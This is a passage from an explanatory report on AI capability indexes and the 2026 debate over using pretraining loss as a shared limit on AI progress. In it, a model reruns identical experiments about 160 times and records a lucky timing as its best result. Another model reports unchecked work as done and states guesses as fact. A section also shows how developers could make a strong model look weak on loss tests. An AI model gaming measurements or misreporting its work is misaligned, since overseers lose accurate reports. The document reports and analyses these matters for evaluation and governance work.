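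A geometric mean would be too severe, because GPT-5's single zero makes the whole score zero. It would also be too sensitive to small gains. If GPT-5 earned one of the ten points for memory storage, its geometric mean would jump from 0 to 49, while its arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 58. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes a compromise that averages the power mean over exponents from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 about 24. A trigger set at 50 would have fired in 2025 under the arithmetic mean but not under Fourati's measure.

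Neither number suits every danger. If a funder fears that a model could explain published work on pathogens to an amateur, the scores of 9 for knowledge and 10 for reading and writing are the most relevant. If the funder fears an AI that runs a company for a year, the zero for memory storage matters more. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define several dangerous kinds of AI, including one that can carry out the whole cycle of AI research without people. Someone who needs a trigger for automated research would do better to start from that definition than from the AGI score.

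### The choice that the ECI leaves open

In the ECI, people choose which benchmarks to include, and a statistical fit sets their weights. Suppose an index contains ten equally sensitive benchmarks, seven on coding and three on other subjects. If a new model's coding scores improve by the equivalent of 10 points of capability and its other scores stay the same, its estimated capability rises by about 7 points. With three coding benchmarks and seven others, it would rise by about 3.

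The choice of components and weights matters largely because models have different mixtures of strengths. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch AI used principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of scores that explain most of the differences between models. The main combination was general capability. The second separated models that are good at working as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. An index with many mathematics tests will therefore rank Claude models lower than an index with many agent tasks, even if both are fitted without error.

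In 2026, outside researchers estimated four abilities for each model: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, agentic work and an older style of question answering. Using four abilities predicted held-out scores better than using a single ability. How AI compared with people also depended on the ability. The best models were above every group of human experts on scientific knowledge but still below experts on abstract puzzles. On agentic work, they were just reaching the level of a skilled generalist in the summer of 2026.

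The drawback is that four abilities need more data, and the researchers had scores for only 6 percent of the possible pairs. They had to add assumptions before repeated runs produced the same four abilities, and even then four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. One assumption was that each new release in a family of models tends to be better than the last. This is reasonable for ranking models, but awkward in a trigger meant to detect how fast they improve.

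A narrower index avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On this index, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

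Here too, the available benchmarks limited what the index could measure. An attacker must find a weakness in software and then write code that exploits it. Epoch AI had plenty of tests of writing exploits, but no test of finding weaknesses that was still hard enough for the best models. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations in May were 262 percent above their 2025 level, but the companies had also started spending much more to find them. The seven-month lead is therefore strong evidence about exploiting weaknesses but weak evidence about finding them.

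The results also depended on which version of a model the testers had. Some people saw no advantage for Mythos Preview over GPT-5.5 because they were using an early checkpoint, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger.

### Anthropic's index enters a risk assessment

The choice of components mattered most in April 2026, when Anthropic became the first developer to use a composite index to help judge whether its own model had crossed a danger threshold. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview assesses the model under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety framework.

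The policy has a threshold for automated AI research, which a model can cross in two ways. It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it could dramatically accelerate AI progress, to roughly two years of progress in one. Only acceleration that comes from AI itself counts, because Anthropic wants to detect a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement. More staff or computing power could double the pace without such a loop.

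Anthropic had earlier relied on a set of automated research tasks. A model that failed them clearly could not automate research. By April, Anthropic's models had passed nearly all of them, so passing showed little. On one task, Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speedup over the starting version, and a 300-fold speedup was expected to take a person 40 hours.

Anthropic therefore turned to the AECI, its own version of the ECI. Anthropic calculated it with the same kind of fit as Epoch AI, using about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models had scores on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the link between the two sets was weak. As a result, AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores, although the two scales look alike.

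Other companies can't train on Anthropic's internal benchmarks, which may also be closer to the work Anthropic cares about. But Anthropic included whatever capability tests it was regularly tracking, which it admits is a form of selection. A company tends to track the skills it is trying to improve, so its index may rise faster than one made by somebody else. Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

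### Three breakpoints and three ratios

To look for acceleration, Anthropic kept only the models that had set a new record and took each one's best configuration. It then calculated the slope ratio three times, with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The system card gives a range from 1.86 to 4.3, and a summary of the method, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, lists the slopes behind it:

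| Break placed at | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

If a funder had decided to pivot at a slope ratio above 2, the same scores would have led to different decisions depending on where the break was placed. The ratio would have easily passed the threshold with the break at Opus 4.6, but not passed it with the break at Opus 4.5. With the break at Sonnet 4.5, the decision would have depended on rounding.

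The ratio of 4.28 is the least trustworthy, because only one new model, Mythos Preview, came after Opus 4.6. The later slope depends heavily on the 61 days between their announcements. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later with the same score, the slope would have been about half as steep. Anthropic began using an early version internally on 24 February, 19 days after it released Opus 4.6. If that version was already as capable as the one announced, dating the model by its first use would have made the slope about three times as steep.

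The score was uncertain, too. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few of them could help measure how capable it was. To estimate the uncertainty, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80 percent of the benchmarks. This shows how much the score changes when some of the chosen benchmarks are left out, but not how it would change if Anthropic had chosen different ones.

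Anthropic also checked the slope ratio by removing whole families of benchmarks and groups of models, and by refitting the index as of each earlier release using only the data available then. The second check tested whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. The company says these checks confirmed that the ratio was relatively stable, but it also concludes that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method. The checks support the finding that the line bent upward, but they don't establish that progress doubled.

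### Four reasons for discounting the bend

Anthropic accepted that its models had started to improve faster. It gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused a doubling.

Anthropic said it could trace the gains to specific research by people. It interviewed those involved, who said they had received no significant help from the AI models of the time. If true, this largely settles the question, but Anthropic concedes that this is the evidence the public is least able to check. The details were commercially sensitive, and only outside reviewers received more of them.

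Another reason was that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, so any help from AI came from earlier models. Any speedup from Mythos Preview itself would appear only in its successors. This argument is correct, but it also means the index gives no advance warning, because by the time the slope shows that a model has accelerated research, the developer has already built the next one.

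Anthropic also argued that when staff work faster, overall progress doesn't speed up by the same factor, because researchers still need computing power to test their ideas. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic estimated that this less than doubled the rate of overall progress, and thought that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

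If progress is proportional to productivity raised to a fixed power e, that result depends on the value assumed for e. If it takes a 40-fold increase in productivity to double progress, e is about 0.19, and a fourfold increase makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. If e is 0.55, the value in Greenblatt's model of software progress, the same increase makes progress about 2.1 times as fast, which is just over the threshold. Greenblatt's own estimate for a fourfold increase was about 1.75 times. METR later suspected that the staff had overestimated the increase. If it was really twofold, progress would be only about 1.5 times as fast, even with e at 0.55.

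Anthropic looked into early claims that Mythos Preview had made major discoveries by itself. In each case the contribution was real but smaller than it first seemed, or of a different kind. Sometimes, for example, the model had reliably carried out a method a person had specified. The company acknowledges a selection bias, since it followed up only on claims of success and would have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

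### The decision

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. It relied most on the experience of its staff, who used the model every day and found it far from able to replace them. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of these decisions, made that judgement after talking with employees and watching how they worked.

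Some of the supporting evidence was weak. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its supporting software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't hold those discussions this time.

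Examples of failure were more persuasive. After speeding up code in one task, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly with identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. It then recorded one of these times as a new best, although its notes gave a slower time as the stable result. A competent researcher would not do this, but a benchmark that counts only the best time would reward it.

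Anthropic withheld the model from the public mainly because it could find and exploit weaknesses in software, not because of the index. The company said that its scaling policy had not required the restriction. The model had not crossed the formal threshold for automated research, but a different danger still led to a change of strategy, so a general index could not have shown which precaution was needed.

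### Whether the trend had really broken

Outsiders disagreed about what the bend meant. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale and compared them with other developers' scores. Earlier Claude models had consistently scored well below OpenAI's, but Mythos Preview was narrowly ahead. On this reading, the bend showed Anthropic catching up rather than faster progress at the frontier of AI as a whole. Greenblatt questioned whether the comparison meant anything. The conversion is fragile because Anthropic's internal tests have little in common with the public ones.

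Mowshowitz took a position between them. He found the comparison with other developers meaningful, but thought the right way to test for a trend was to compare Claude models with each other. Earlier Claude models scored badly on the ECI because of particular weaknesses that Mythos Preview probably shared, so if it no longer lagged behind, something had changed. He attributed the change to size, since Mythos Preview was larger than Anthropic's Opus models and the company had learned how to train a model of that size usefully.

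Much of this dispute comes from the choice of which models to include, because the same score can break from the trend in one set of models and fit the trend in another. Someone who asks whether Anthropic's research has sped up should look only at Anthropic's models, as its policy does. A funder who wants to know how soon any developer will reach a dangerous level should look at the best model, whoever made it.

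Claude Opus 4.7 followed Mythos Preview by nine days and was close to the earlier trend. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 placed it about 1 point above the line fitted to earlier models, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. That line rises 13.6 points a year, so 5.8 points is about five months of progress. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz took the result as support for the explanation based on size. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI was speeding up research, because Mythos Preview had little opportunity to help build Opus 4.7 in nine days.

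### One jump or a faster trend

Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, was a better test of whether Mythos Preview had started a lasting acceleration. If it had, Mythos 5 should have been further above the old trend line than Mythos Preview was. Anthropic reported a score of 161.3 for Mythos 5 and 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview, a gain of 2.4 points in two months. At the old pace, the gain would have been 2.3 points, and at double that pace, about 4.7. Anthropic concluded that progress had jumped once and then continued at its earlier rate.

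The gain fits that interpretation almost perfectly, but the measurement was too imprecise to prove it. The two predictions differ by only 2.3 points, while the 95 percent interval for Mythos 5 runs from 157.3 to 165.4. Some errors affect both models and cancel out in the comparison, so the gain is probably less uncertain than the interval suggests. Still, it is hard to tell a jump from an acceleration over only two months.

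A single jump can also look like an acceleration to anyone who fits a straight line. Suppose an index rises by 13.6 points a year, apart from one jump of 5.8 points in the middle of the most recent year. A straight line fitted to many evenly spaced results from that year has a slope of about 22, so the slope ratio is 1.6. A year later the ratio would begin to fall, whereas with a lasting acceleration it would stay high. A funder could reduce false alarms by waiting to see whether the ratio falls, but would then respond later to a real acceleration.

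Later in 2026, Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, about as far above the old trend as other recent Mythos models. Anthropic now described the jump as "a one-time event". In the assessment described in the section on dashboards, METR instead found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Describing the same period as a jump or as a steeper slope is a modelling choice that greatly affects a forecast of the next two years.

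A model's score can also change when the components do. Anthropic adds benchmarks and refits the whole index for each report. Between the Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 reports, the score of Mythos 5 fell from 161.3 to 159.5, though the model had not changed. That drop equals about seven weeks of progress at the old rate. Comparing scores across the two reports would make Mythos 5.1 look 0.7 points better than Mythos 5, but in the new fit it was 2.5 points better. Such shifts were well within the stated error, but a trigger fixed at 160 would have fired for Mythos 5 in June and no longer fired for it under the new fit.

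| Model | Score in June report | Score in Mythos 5.1 report |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, best version | 158.9 | Not stated |
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 159.5 |
| Opus 5 | Not yet released | 160.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | Not yet released | 162.0 |

A single average can hide uneven progress, staying on trend while a skill that matters for automated research moves ahead. In METR's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.1 was markedly better than public models at speeding up the training of a small language model within a fixed budget, but it remained below expert level on the two tests that required the most judgement. METR considered the training result consistent with above-trend progress in some skills that matter for AI research, though it thought Anthropic might have trained the model on similar tasks.

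Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses an even clearer example, a system that Anthropic calls Model 2 and keeps for internal use. It scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the AECI, or about a month of progress, but much higher on a test of whether models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic had not given it the broad range of skills that the AECI rewards. The narrow test would be the better guide for a trigger about automated research, even though the AECI combines far more evidence.

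Anthropic built one such test, CoBench, from its own engineering history. A model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and must find the cause of a problem that staff later solved. Anthropic expects that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. The 85 percent threshold is close to a milestone with a fixed value and is easier to interpret than a score of 162, but Anthropic chose both the threshold and the problems, and another AI model does the grading.

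### The part that judgement played

Without the bend in the AECI line, Anthropic might have avoided asking whether AI was responsible for the gains. It would have had less reason to interview its researchers about their source or to publish its reasons for thinking that AI was not responsible. Readers then challenged those published reasons.

But the AECI could not have decided the matter by itself, because Anthropic had named no slope ratio that would settle the question. The index could help justify a reassuring conclusion but not overturn one. Anthropic uses it to rule out danger. If there is no general acceleration, the company can be reasonably sure that AI is not causing one, and if there is, people must investigate. When the trend steepened in April, they investigated and attributed the change to human research. When it didn't steepen further in June and afterwards, the company cited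 this as evidence that the threshold had not been crossed.

A steady slope also does not rule out danger. If research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, AI could be making a large and growing contribution while the overall pace stays the same. Something like this may have been happening. Anthropic said that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May. In its August risk report, it called internal use of AI a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress. It rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, partly because it saw early signs of possible acceleration.

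Anthropic filled the gap with staff judgement, some of which it gradually made easier to examine. For Mythos 5, it reviewed 886 examples of everyday use. In 41 the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or checked when it wasn't. These counts are better evidence of whether a model can replace a researcher than a two-point difference on the AECI. But Anthropic chose both the sample and the definition of a failure, which weakens the evidence.

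A funder using such an index could settle more of these choices before the next result arrives. It could fix the list of benchmarks, the rule for placing the breakpoint and the method of dating a model, and name the person who will judge whether AI caused any acceleration. It could also follow the OECD handbook's advice to recalculate an index under many reasonable alternatives, and pivot only if, for example, at least 70 percent of them pass the threshold. With a threshold just above 2, only one of Anthropic's three breakpoints in April would have passed, so the funder would have started a review instead of moving its money. That review would have had to rely on interviews that only Anthropic could conduct.

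## Whether developers could agree on one number: the 2026 debate over pretraining loss

An index that one company calculates from its own tests can't easily serve as a limit for several companies. Developers who want to slow down together need a number that each can measure and all accept. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss and use it in shared safety limits. Anthropic replied 12 days later with its own loss curve and a list of objections.

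### How to calculate pretraining loss

A language model first learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a *base model*. Later training, including reinforcement learning, teaches the base model to solve problems and follow instructions. Pretraining loss measures how badly the base model predicts text it has not seen.

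Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". At each point, the tester looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next, and takes the negative of its natural logarithm. The average of these values is the loss. Two invented models might do as follows, if each word is one token:

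| Next word | Probability from Model A | Probability from Model B |
|---|---|---|
| really | 20% | 30% |
| like | 50% | 60% |
| chocolate | 40% | 50% |
| **Loss** | **1.07** | **0.80** |

For Model A, the three values are 1.61, 0.69 and 0.92, which average 1.07. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so Model A has a perplexity of 2.9 and Model B of 2.2. Model A's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 2.9 equally likely words. No model can reach a loss of zero on real text, because more than one word could often come next, such as "cheese" in this example.

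OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same sample of its internal code, which it had kept out of their training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German report, lists some of the values and the abilities that Pachocki associates with them. The third column converts each loss into the typical probability the model gave the right token.

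| Model | Loss | Typical probability | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 47% | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

These small steps multiply over a long text. The newer model gives a typical 100-token passage about three million times the probability that GPT-4 gives it.

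### What Pachocki proposed

Pachocki argues that most of the many techniques in modern AI only draw on intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a model to predict text. If so, pretraining loss tracks the source of new abilities, not just one result as a benchmark does. Benchmarks also become less useful as models master them, whereas OpenAI has used the same loss scale since GPT-3.5. That scale would still work if AI systems did most of the research themselves.

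Pachocki's sense of urgency comes from what happened in mathematics soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single thread on the company's internal chat. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research from 2027, and that methods for aligning and monitoring models would hardly keep up.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the proposal. Developers would first agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, before anyone uses one. They would also adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and promise not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning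 for signs of misbehaviour. Once developers reached the milestone, they would move to the next limit.

The condition for stopping is therefore much clearer than the condition for starting again. Anyone with the data can check whether a loss is below 0.70, but developers could argue for months about whether a new monitor counts as a successor to the old kind. Requiring a monitor to catch, say, 95 percent of the sabotage that outsiders plant would settle more of those arguments. Pachocki leaves such details to a future industry standard.

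Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea in an essay of 30 November. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they proposed successive limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and suggested measuring this by perplexity. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. But a loss of 0.70 doesn't correspond to any known distance above human ability, so someone would have to establish that link separately.

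### Four difficulties that Pachocki names

Developers can't compare their figures directly, because each measures loss on its own data. They also use different *tokenizers*, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and each model's negative log probabilities add up to 120. If one company's tokenizer cuts the passage into 120 tokens and the other's cuts it into 150, the models' losses are 1.00 and 0.80. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion.

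Loss also doesn't show what a model can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki himself expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. A tripwire like those Karnofsky describes corresponds to a specific way of causing harm, whereas a limit at 0.70 would be a precaution against unknown capabilities.

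Improvements made after pretraining don't register at all. Anthropic's reply concentrates on this difficulty, although Pachocki had already acknowledged it.

Finally, nobody knows how low loss can go. Suppose part of OpenAI's code is impossible for any model to predict, which sets a floor of 0.60. A fall from 0.70 to 0.65 would then remove half of the avoidable loss. If the floor is 0.30, the same fall would remove only an eighth. Equal drops in loss may therefore bring very unequal gains in ability, which makes it hard to decide how far apart to set a series of limits.

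### The fall that began in February 2026

METR examined the data two days after OpenAI published it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two joined lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The Swedish site Techkoll reports that other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about four to ten (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

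The ratio varies so much because the earlier slope is close to zero. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If the earlier slope had been 0.016 a year instead of 0.022, the ratio would have been nearly ten. A funder who wanted a trigger based on loss would do better to track how far loss falls each year than to use a ratio with such a small denominator.

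The new rate leaves much less lead time. At 0.156 a year, a developer would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with nearly three years at the old rate.

A plausible explanation for the sudden fall is that OpenAI had work to catch up on. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong user points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Brockman then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The model that gw thinks solved the Millennium problem came another five or six months later, which is enough time for one more very large training run. gw calls this catch-up explanation the hypothesis to beat, but doesn't claim to have proved it, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

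If gw is right, the long-run average may be a better guide than either slope. OpenAI's loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in about four years, or roughly 0.06 a year. At that pace, it would reach 0.70 in about a year. A developer who expects that drop in five months could make a very different decision about when to start building a better monitor than one who expects it in a year.

Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact. OpenAI tested its models on code, and recent models have had more training on code, so they might have improved faster on this sample than on text in general. Mowshowitz doubts the curve is an artefact but adds that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. He also reports a concern that the figures may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that packs more text into each token raises the loss per token,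 so part of the flat stretch before 2026 could be an artefact even if the later fall is real.

According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the acceleration is less clear than in OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That would fit gw's account, since a company that had not fallen behind would have less to catch up on.

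### When loss and capability disagree

The capability indexes show no matching break in early 2026. They did show one in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat:

| Period | OpenAI's pretraining loss | Highest ECI scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Little change | Rate of rise roughly doubles |
| From February 2026 | Falls about seven times as fast | No matching break |

So a trigger based on pretraining loss would have missed the 2024 acceleration, and one based on the index's slope would have missed whatever happened in February 2026.

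nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that was still running in late 2026, helps to explain the 2024 result. Only OpenAI's models sped up on the ECI that year, and since they then held most of the records, the whole frontier seemed to speed up. Anthropic's models had a similar break in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both companies got the same boost from reinforcement learning at different times. A measure that ignores reinforcement learning would have shown neither.

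METR offered a possible explanation for the 2026 mismatch in a research note of 5 December, which had less review than its full reports. Models differ in how well they use extra output, such as long reasoning before an answer. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. METR thinks the balance between this skill and prediction has varied among OpenAI's models over time. The ECI doesn't limit how much output models can use, so it reflects both abilities.

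Individual models show how large the gap can be. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Two more OpenAI models complete the picture:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Nearly the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
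| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o1 are 15.5 points apart, more than a year of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes the gain to training in multi-step reasoning, which it says didn't take much more computing power. A limit on training compute would probably have missed the gain too.

The other pair, GPT-4.5 and o3, is more awkward for Pachocki because pretraining loss ranks them in the wrong order. A limit set between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. On the public index, o1 and o3 have similar scores, about 143 and 147 in Epoch AI's figures, so this problem doesn't depend on one company's choice of benchmarks.

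### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He thanked Pachocki for sharing data that companies rarely release, published Anthropic's loss curve in return and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He wants to avoid recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever better AI systems) without human oversight.

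Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" because it helps a developer forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. This is also its main attraction as a trigger. Developers can estimate the final loss of a large training run from smaller ones and track it during training, so they could stop before the most capable version exists. They can get an ECI score only once a model is ready to take tests. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes says loss is a much better basis for a limit than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration came from using compute more efficiently. If a developer halves the compute it needs to reach a loss of 0.70, a limit on loss still applies.

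Kaplan objects that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily manipulate it, and that a limit would push them towards other kinds of training. On the first point, Techkoll reports Kaplan's observation that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability, on the ECI and other measures, with almost no change in loss.

A limit would also give developers a reason to change what they do, which could make an incomplete measure less useful. As Lorica summarises the argument, companies that couldn't pretrain a better base model would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. A model trained this way may learn to cheat if cheating is rewarded. The limit could therefore slow AI progress but make the remaining progress more dangerous. Companies could also use the delay to find better ways of training.

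Governments have faced a similar problem before. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that new laws in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China largely assumed AI would advance through more pretraining, just as companies were turning to reasoning models.

### How much progress a limit would stop

The strength of Kaplan's objection depends on how fast models could improve with no change in loss. Ivanov estimated this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each model's base model, corrected for the tokenizer, and fitted a formula that predicts the finished model's ECI score from this loss and its release date. The release date stands in for everything apart from pretraining that improves over time.

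The formula accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. About 52 percent of the progress (95 percent interval 35 to 75 percent) would therefore have continued without any improvement in loss. Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for the leading companies' models.

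An older comparison by Epoch AI gives a similar estimate. Since September 2024, the best ECI scores have risen by 14 points a year, but models without reasoning training have gained only 6. If those 6 points are roughly the gain from better pretraining, then pretraining accounts for about 43 percent of the total gain, close to the 48 percent that Ivanov's result implies. The comparison is rough because developers have also put less effort into models that don't reason.

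If a cap halved the pace, a model would take about ten months instead of five to get from 174, the record held by Claude Fable 5.2, to 180. The extra five months or so of lead time would help a developer building a monitor, but would not much help a funder whose projects take three years.

Ivanov's figure describes a period without a cap, when companies were free to improve everything at once. Under a cap, they would move staff and computing power to reinforcement learning, so progress might slow by less than half, though it could also slow by more. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord found from OpenAI's data that a developer needs about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much compute when it answers. Companies could afford recent increases in reinforcement learning compute only because they started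 from a very low base. If Ord is right, developers under a cap would have to rely increasingly on longer reasoning, which makes every answer more expensive. Loss wouldn't show that kind of progress either, but the expense would limit how widely people could use it.

Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measures agreed closely, and the choice between them hardly changed the result. This makes it less likely that testing on code explains OpenAI's curve, as Ord worried it might, though Ivanov didn't test OpenAI's models.

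### How to make a strong model look weak

A limit on loss would reward companies for making their models look bad on tests, when they normally try to make them look good. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token with a Z in it, so its loss is infinite if the test contains one, but it could still be extremely capable.

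An auditor would notice that at once, but a milder version might be harder to spot. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.70, and its developer trains it to assign a probability of one in a million to symbols that make up 1 percent of the test. Each of those symbols adds 13.8 to the total before averaging. The measured loss rises to 0.83, which makes the model look weaker than the models OpenAI already offers, and the developer could later undo the change with a little more training.

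Larsen and colleagues think that competent auditors could catch most such tricks by reading the training code and data, and by briefly training the model further to bring out any ability the developer had hidden. Cases are harder when a developer has a respectable reason for a change that also raises loss. For example, it might train its models to predict several tokens at once or to fill in gaps in a text. Auditors would then have to decide whether this was manipulation or ordinary research.

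### Adopting an imperfect limit

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published their analysis two days before Kaplan's reply. They consider a simple version of the proposal, in which companies stop training models with lower loss for at least the next few months. They conclude that this would be good, "but less good than other pacing proposals".

They take the problem of reinforcement learning at least as seriously as Kaplan does. They find it plausible that a developer could turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone, and that this system could probably build even smarter ones despite the cap. But they see this as a reason to add more limits later. A first agreement would still slow progress somewhat and give companies a standard they could amend. It would do harm only if it made companies less willing to accept something better.

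They worry more about overhang, their term for progress that developers have discovered but are not yet using. If a company kept improving its methods during a pause, it could catch up very quickly once the pause ended, and others could get the methods through theft or a leak. For example, if research continued at the 2026 pace during a six-month cap at 0.76, the company could then train a model at about 0.68, crossing the whole range in which Pachocki expects transformative new abilities in a single step.

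Larsen and colleagues reply that most ways of slowing AI create some overhang, and that a cap on loss creates less than a cap on all capabilities, because later training can continue. They would support the limit much more strongly if companies also restricted research on better pretraining methods. That restriction would be harder to verify than a limit on loss, which an outsider can measure, because researchers can keep ideas for better methods to themselves. They also want a reasonable third party to decide whether companies are keeping to the limit, because Pachocki doesn't say who would.

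Larsen and colleagues are less troubled by the unknown floor of pretraining loss and its unclear link to abilities. Both problems make it hard to choose when a limit should begin, but Larsen and colleagues think it should begin now. Someone who disagrees would have to take both problems more seriously.

Mowshowitz grants that all metrics have issues but doesn't treat this as a reason to wait. He finds loss highly useful even though he estimates that it misses "at least half the picture", which is close to what Ivanov measured on the same day. He would at first accept figures that can't be compared between companies, because the change from one model to the next already shows whether a company is speeding up. He also complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but hadn't named a concrete alternative. Kaplan partly answered this complaint four days later by publishing Anthropic's curve.

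### What the two companies disagree about

Pachocki and Kaplan agree more than the titles of the commentaries suggest. Neither proposes using loss alone: Pachocki wants limits based on loss "and other measurements", and Kaplan writes that "a complete pacing regime" would have to make up for the weaknesses of loss. They both accept that reinforcement learning improves models without lowering loss, and think that companies should not let AI advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. Both also released figures that could help their competitors.

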